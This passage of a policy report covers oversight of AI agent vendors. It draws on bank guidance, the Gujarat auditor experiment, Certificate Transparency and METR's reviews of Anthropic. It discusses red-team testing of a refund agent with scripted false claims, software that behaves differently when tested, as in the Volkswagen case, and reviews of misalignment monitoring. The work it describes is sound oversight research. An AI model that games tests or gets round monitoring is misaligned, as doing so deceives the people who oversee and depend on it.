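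US regulators leave more to each bank. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the three federal bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), is not binding. It lets a bank use SOC reports and certificates, and suggests that the bank consider whether their scope and results are relevant to the activity it is outsourcing. A bank may also share the work of checking a supplier with other firms, but it should weigh the conclusions against its own circumstances, and it remains responsible. Depending on the risk, it may test the supplier's controls directly.

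In September, the banking agencies issued a draft to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. The draft would drop the special category of "critical activities" and ask banks to concentrate on material financial harm and violations of law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and banks could draw on consortia, standard-setting organizations and the work of outside auditors. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the comment period to 16 December. The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish the new one.

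Concentrating on the largest risks is sensible, and it matches the advice to test three agents well instead of 40 vendors badly. Under the draft, though, banks might no longer keep a full inventory of low-risk suppliers, which could make correlated blind spots harder to see. The draft's examples of low risk include administrative and clerical tasks, but an AI tool that does clerical work can still have access to a company's systems, as Vercel learned from Context AI.

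The FDIC may also encourage more sharing. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, reports that the FDIC is in early talks with bank trade groups about a body that would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks. A competent shared certificate would clearly help a small bank whose own review would miss most flaws. But hundreds of banks would then depend on the same scope of checks, so who chose that scope would matter a great deal.

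Separate US guidance on the models that banks use, issued in April 2026, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. According to an FDIC notice, the guidance discusses how to validate models bought from a vendor, so the exclusion leaves buyers of AI agents without advice they could have used.

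New York State's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it regulates on 21 October 2025 about suppliers of cloud computing, AI and other technology. The letter responded partly to gaps the department had found in its reviews, according to Jones Day's *NY Department of Financial Services Signals Increased Scrutiny of Third-Party Technology Risk* (2025). It added no requirements. The state's cybersecurity regulation already requires these firms to have written policies on supplier risk, including due diligence, contract terms and periodic assessments, according to Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Publishes Industry Guidance on Managing Cyber Risks*. Kaitlin Asrow, who then ran the department, said that regulated firms are "still ultimately accountable for protecting consumers and managing risk," Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

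Accountability gives a firm a reason to check, but it does not solve the free-rider problem. If a regulator holds each of 100 banks responsible, they may all do similar reviews and keep the results to themselves.

### Contract rights that make checking possible

A client that wants to run these tests should settle a few rights before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale:

- written permission to try to trick the agent, which a vendor's standard terms may forbid, and a test copy to do it on;
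- the ability to export its own logs in full;
- notice before the vendor changes the model or adds a supplier that can reach the client's data;
- a promise to fix any confirmed flaw for every client and to tell them about it;
- freedom to describe a flaw to other clients once the vendor has had time to fix it;
- the right to suspend the agent at any time without a penalty.

The fourth and fifth do little for the client that negotiates them, so the free-rider problem tends to keep them out of contracts. But requesting them takes almost no effort, and if a few clients obtain them, everyone benefits.

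Firms other than banks can borrow useful contract wording from the rules for banks. The EU regulation requires contracts to give the firm the right to obtain information, carry out inspections and audits, and run tests. The 2023 US guidance suggests terms that let the firm audit the supplier directly or send an independent party, and that require the supplier to give notice of major operational changes and correct problems.

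Vendors have fair reasons to resist client testing. If 100 clients attacked the live agent whenever they liked, they could slow it down for everyone, and the vendor's staff could not tell a client's test from a real fraud. Testing on a separate copy of the agent solves most of this. The vendor can also reasonably ask for a few weeks to repair a flaw before a client tells others about it.

Large customers can have trouble too. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators said the companies that run banks' core systems sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank with little bargaining power should work out what it can't verify, decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and, if it can't, consider using another supplier or doing the work itself. Several banks may also negotiate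 as a group.

A shop with five employees is unlikely to get any of these rights, and it may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or go without the agent. It can still set a daily cap on refunds at its payment provider, learn how to cancel the agent's access there, and compare ten refunds a month with its own orders, all without the vendor's permission.

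## Designing assessment schemes that keep independent scrutiny

Standard-setters, insurers, regulators and large groups of buyers can change how auditors examine vendors, which a shop with five employees can't do, and one change to a scheme reaches every firm that relies on it. They need to keep shared audits cheap while lowering the chance that all the clients miss the same flaw. Clients can share a blind spot because they rely on the same criteria, auditor or supplier, or because they copy one another, and most reforms address only one or two of these causes.

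### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

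Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
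- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random fifth of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

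Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without drawing attention, but engineers who repeated the measurements found only 19% there. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. An honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than most plants paid, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

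The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them. Since these were the same firms, better incentives explain the change.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

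Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. They do argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor who earns a generous fee, and with checks alone, an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

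### What carries over to software audits

The old Gujarat system resembles the market for SOC 2 reports, where vendors choose and pay their auditors and some pay very little. The AICPA, or a group of large buyers, could adapt the new system to software by keeping a list of firms qualified to examine AI agents, assigning one at random to each vendor, collecting a fixed fee, and sending a second firm to redo a fifth of the audits. The second firm would go back to the vendor's own records, for example by inspecting the same 25 software changes, whereas peer reviewers mostly read the auditor's papers. An auditor who faked ten audits would have an 89% chance of having at least one redone.

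This would reduce the risk that clients share a bad auditor, but it would not fix gaps in shared criteria. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, so they would not have noticed a chemical missing from the list. Paying for accuracy could make the gap worse, because an auditor who earns more by matching a colleague's results has little reason to spend time testing anything the colleague won't.

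Audit accuracy is also harder to score in software. A second firm can recount the changes that lacked an approval, or run the same 300 false claims through the same version of the agent. But it can't easily determine which of two honest auditors is right about whether the vendor's risk assessment was thorough enough, so performance pay would suit only the countable parts of an audit.

The biggest difference between plant audits in Gujarat and software certification is legal force. A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit risked closure, yet about 30% of plants in the sample submitted none in a given year. A software vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can buy another certificate. Random assignment would therefore work best where someone can insist on it, such as an insurer that won't cover an AI agent without it, or a few large retailers that agree to accept nothing else.

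The pollution result also depended on enforcement, since the regulator could punish a plant for a bad reading. Customers would have to enforce standards on software vendors themselves. If the refund vendor's 100 clients file the report without reading it, having an honest auditor makes no difference.

The audit fee in Gujarat nearly doubled, and the repeat measurements cost extra. Many vendors would object to paying twice as much, although it is misleading to compare the price of a real audit with the price of one that nobody carried out.

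### Opening the evidence to outsiders

Even with random assignment, only the vendor, the auditor and the checkers can see the evidence. The web has a system that makes some of this kind of evidence public. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, which vouches that the visitor has reached the real site. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and nearly any of them can issue one for any site, so one careless authority can put visitors to any site at risk.

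In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that outside auditors had approved, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Attackers used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public found out in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

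Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper set out in a 2013 specification. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs, which several organizations run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate to the log within a fixed time, usually a day.
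3. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without them since 2018.
4. Anyone can read the logs. A company can watch for certificates in its own name and ask the authority to cancel any it never requested.

Readers don't have to trust the operators to leave old entries alone. Software computes a short fingerprint of every certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one is left. Altering any old entry would change the final fingerprint, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could detect the change. In a log of a million certificates, a reader can quickly confirm that a particular certificate is there using only about 20 fingerprints.

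In 2015 Google noticed in the logs that Symantec, then one of the biggest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec raised its count to 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

Symantec had outside auditors throughout the affair, but an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch of improperly issued certificates in January 2017. The investigation spread to certificates that Symantec's partner companies had issued after poor checks. Google estimated that there were at least 30,000 of these, a figure Symantec disputed. In 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's old certificates.

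A log helps only if somebody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure. Although the certificates were in the public logs and Cloudflare has its own monitoring, it learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out.

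### What a log of agent certificates could contain

No such log exists for attestations about AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry comes closest, but it shows what a vendor currently holds, and a buyer needs the history too. An entry for the refund agent could contain:

- the agent's name, the model and version it ran on, and what it could do without approval;
- the edition of the criteria, and the categories the vendor left out;
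- the name of the audit firm, with the dates it started work, the period it tested and the day it signed;
- the number of tests of each kind, and how many the agent failed the first time;
- every later retest, suspension or withdrawal;
- the suppliers that the audit excluded;
- a fingerprint of the full report, so that a client can confirm its copy is the one the auditor signed.

Anyone could then count how many reports an audit firm signed in a year, and notice if a firm with six staff signed 500. A buyer could see that the refund vendor changed its model in September and was not retested afterward. Insurers could count how many certified agents depend on one model provider.

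The log could expose copied reports without publishing them. The auditor would remove the company's name from each test result and post only a fingerprint of the result. Identical results have identical fingerprints, so 259 reports with the same ungrammatical sentence about security incidents would have stood out at once. A cheat could defeat this by changing one comma in each report, and a stock phrase like "No exceptions noted" would match across unrelated reports. Still, the log would allow a comparison that the accusers in the Delve case could make only after a leak.

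This design reduces the danger of a shared bad auditor and makes shared suppliers easier to find, but it does little about poor criteria. Nobody outside the refund vendor can tell whether its agent deserved to pass, whereas Google can recognize a false web certificate immediately because it knows which certificates it requested. Entries for forged reports and overstretched auditors would look wrong, but a careful audit that tested the wrong things would produce a normal-looking entry.

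Running the log would cost little, since each entry is small. A public list of suppliers would reduce vendors' privacy, though, and help attackers choose which software library to break into. The operator could show supplier names only to insurers and regulators, but that would exclude independent researchers, whose scrutiny has helped the web so much. Vendors would also need a reason to join. Certificate authorities joined because browsers such as Chrome would otherwise have rejected their certificates, and large buyers or an insurer would need to put similar pressure on vendors.

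### Varying the examination

Even an honest auditor working in public can miss a flaw that no test looks for, but a different kind of test may reveal it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

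A laboratory test of the refund agent is a set of scripted false claims. In a road test, an assessor would take 200 refunds that the agent paid last month and check in the shops' own records whether each shopper had bought the item. If 2% of the payments were false, the sample would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. This would catch the flaw that makes the agent pay for orders that never existed, even if nobody had anticipated the shopper's wording.

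A scheme can build in variety in four ways.

| Design | Shared source it reduces | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and rotating tests | Criteria, when vendors prepare only for known tests | The certifier has to keep writing tests, and vendors find a failure harder to dispute | The vendor recognizes the tester and treats it differently |
| A second assessor with a different method | Criteria and auditor | A second fee | The vendor picks a friendly one, or both assessors rely on the same documents |
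| An audit that a group of customers commissions | Auditor, and reliance on other firms' example | Time to agree on a scope, and legal advice if the members compete | The group adopts a standard questionnaire as its scope |
| Hours that the assessor spends as it chooses | Criteria | Less time for the standard tests | The assessor picks something easy, or the same thing every year |

A certifier should assume that each hidden test can surprise a vendor only once, because the refund agent runs on the vendor's systems and the vendor's logs record every test message as soon as it arrives. The certifier should also send its test claims from accounts that look like those of ordinary shoppers.

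Rotating the tests makes up for some of this. In the earlier example of 100 tricks, vendors had prepared for the 60 that the scheme tested and were left with 35 weaknesses among the other 40. Suppose the certifier instead draws a fresh 60 from the full list each quarter, and vendors fix whatever they fail. About 14 of the 35 weaknesses would survive the first draw and about six the second. Weaknesses to tricks that aren't on the list would survive every draw, so rotation can't replace a different method.

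European banks and insurers already audit large cloud providers jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Such audits also ease the free-rider problem. In the earlier model, a $2,000 review of the area everyone neglects cut each client's chance of exposure by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $80 to a client that stands to lose $20,000. No client would pay for that review alone, but split among 100 clients it costs $20 each, and a group of 25 would break even.

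The members also learn what the assessor found, which is better evidence than a list of customers. They lose this advantage if the group publishes only that it accepted the vendor.

Letting assessors choose how to spend some of their hours helps the standard-setter as well as the client. If 20 assessors a year each picked one of ten neglected areas at random, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them examined any given area. A standard-setter that collected the results would learn which areas belong in the next edition of the standard. It should ask assessors to report what they chose and why, because otherwise they will tend to do less work in those hours.

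### Giving outside reviewers deeper access

All of these designs assume that the assessor can see enough to find the problem. The largest AI developers have begun to experiment with how much to show assessors. Their experience matters to agent vendors because many vendors depend on these developers' models, and most auditors work under similar limits on what they can see.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks of its own systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's conclusion that, as of July, catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was unlikely. The reviewers all work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable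 enough to cause such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but it did neither and prompted only minor changes. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. A client that reads only a vendor's public summary may miss such weaknesses.

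Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced much broader access for future work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require some redactions.

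In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public therefore could not see much of the basis for METR's judgment.

The published material was still informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed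 that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. This lets outside scientists check the reviewers' work and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer. She admits that it has limits, since METR published its methods for one investigation without the prompts or the code. She also argues that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so reviewers should investigate open questions instead of checking claims one by one. An auditor who tests whether the refund vendor has "industry-standard security" faces the same difficulty.

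Deep access mainly reduces the risk from shared criteria, because reviewers can follow up on whatever looks odd. It can also help them examine a shared supplier that every vendor has excluded from its attestation. This work is expensive, and few organizations have people who can do it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

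When reviewers are scarce, companies also come to depend on the same ones. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. This makes the companies easier to compare, but anything METR overlooks could go unnoticed at all four. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which helps if the evaluators use different methods.

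Reviewers who sit in a company's offices may also grow reluctant to criticize it, because the company could withdraw their access. There is little sign of this at METR so far. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's February edition did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic expanded METR's access afterward.

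The best part of these terms is METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depend on what was removed. A group of buyers could borrow this term at no cost. SOC 2 reports have no line for such a disclosure, but a client of the refund vendor would learn a lot from a sentence stating that the auditor asked for the log of wrong refunds and the vendor declined to provide it.

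### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance with the state's AI safety law and their internal controls. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York ask such companies only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

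The law gives auditors more access than most SOC 2 auditors get. A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. It may have no financial interest in the developer except its fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

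But the developer still picks the auditor, pays it and can choose another one next year. The plants in Gujarat had the same power, and their auditors also worked under strict rules. A fixed fee removes the most direct pressure, but the auditor still hopes to be rehired, which Duflo and colleagues list among the reasons auditors went easy on plants. However, a national audit firm that signs a false report on a famous AI company has far more reputation to lose than a small firm in Surat had. Illinois could lower the risk further by choosing the auditor itself, if there are enough qualified firms to choose from.

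Outsiders will see little of the auditor's work. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys such a model, plus five years, but no state body has an explicit right to see the report, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law firms do not mention a second examiner who would repeat some of the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

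The audit's scope may also disappoint buyers. Skadden and Latham & Watkins describe an audit of compliance, while Crowell & Moring describes one that examines the models' risks and the measures against them. Under the narrower reading, a developer that faithfully carried out a weak safety plan could pass. Under either reading, the audit concerns catastrophic risks, so the refund vendor's clients would learn something about how well their model provider is run, but not whether its model accepts a false story about a kettle.

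### Cost and comparability

The main objection to variety is that it defeats the purpose of a standard. A buyer choosing between two refund agents wants to know that both took the same test. If one assessor spends its free hours on fraud and the other on privacy, the results aren't comparable, and a vendor that drew the harder assessor has a fair complaint. Variety also costs money, which is hardest on small vendors. If every insurer and buyers' group added its own examination, vendors would again have to answer a different list of questions for each one.

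Splitting the audit into a common core and a varied part can address most of these problems. Every vendor undergoes the same core assessment, which buyers use to compare vendors. The assessor reports the varied part separately, as a list of problems found and repaired, with no score. A vendor would lose its certificate only for leaving a serious problem unrepaired, so being assigned a strict assessor would mean some extra engineering work and a better product. One varied part can serve all of a vendor's clients, so each vendor still needs only one examination.

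The split leaves the auditor less time for the core, and the model from the previous section can illustrate the effect. In that model, a tenth of serious flaws lie outside every reviewer's scope. Suppose the auditor moves a fifth of its time to that neglected area and finds 40% of the flaws there, while its miss rate on the core rises from 11% to 15%. For clients that rely on the audit alone, the chance of an undetected flaw falls only from 2% to 1.95%. If five clients also do ordinary reviews of their own, it falls from 1.05% to 0.67%, because they catch most of what the auditor now misses in the core. The inputs are invented, but in general an examiner should gain most by looking elsewhere when many others already repeat the standard tests.

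Comparable scores are also less useful than they appear when the test is public. If two agents score perfectly on 60 known tricks, that shows only that their vendors can prepare for those tricks. The varied part of the test would give buyers a rough idea of how well each vendor handles tricks it hasn't prepared for, even though those tricks would differ between vendors.

If part of an assessment varies between assessors, the scheme also needs a way to add their discoveries to the shared core. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so a trick that one assessor finds in November could be in the core for every vendor by January. The AICPA's criteria change far more slowly, so an auditor who finds a new kind of fraud can protect one vendor's customers now, but it may take years to protect everyone else's.
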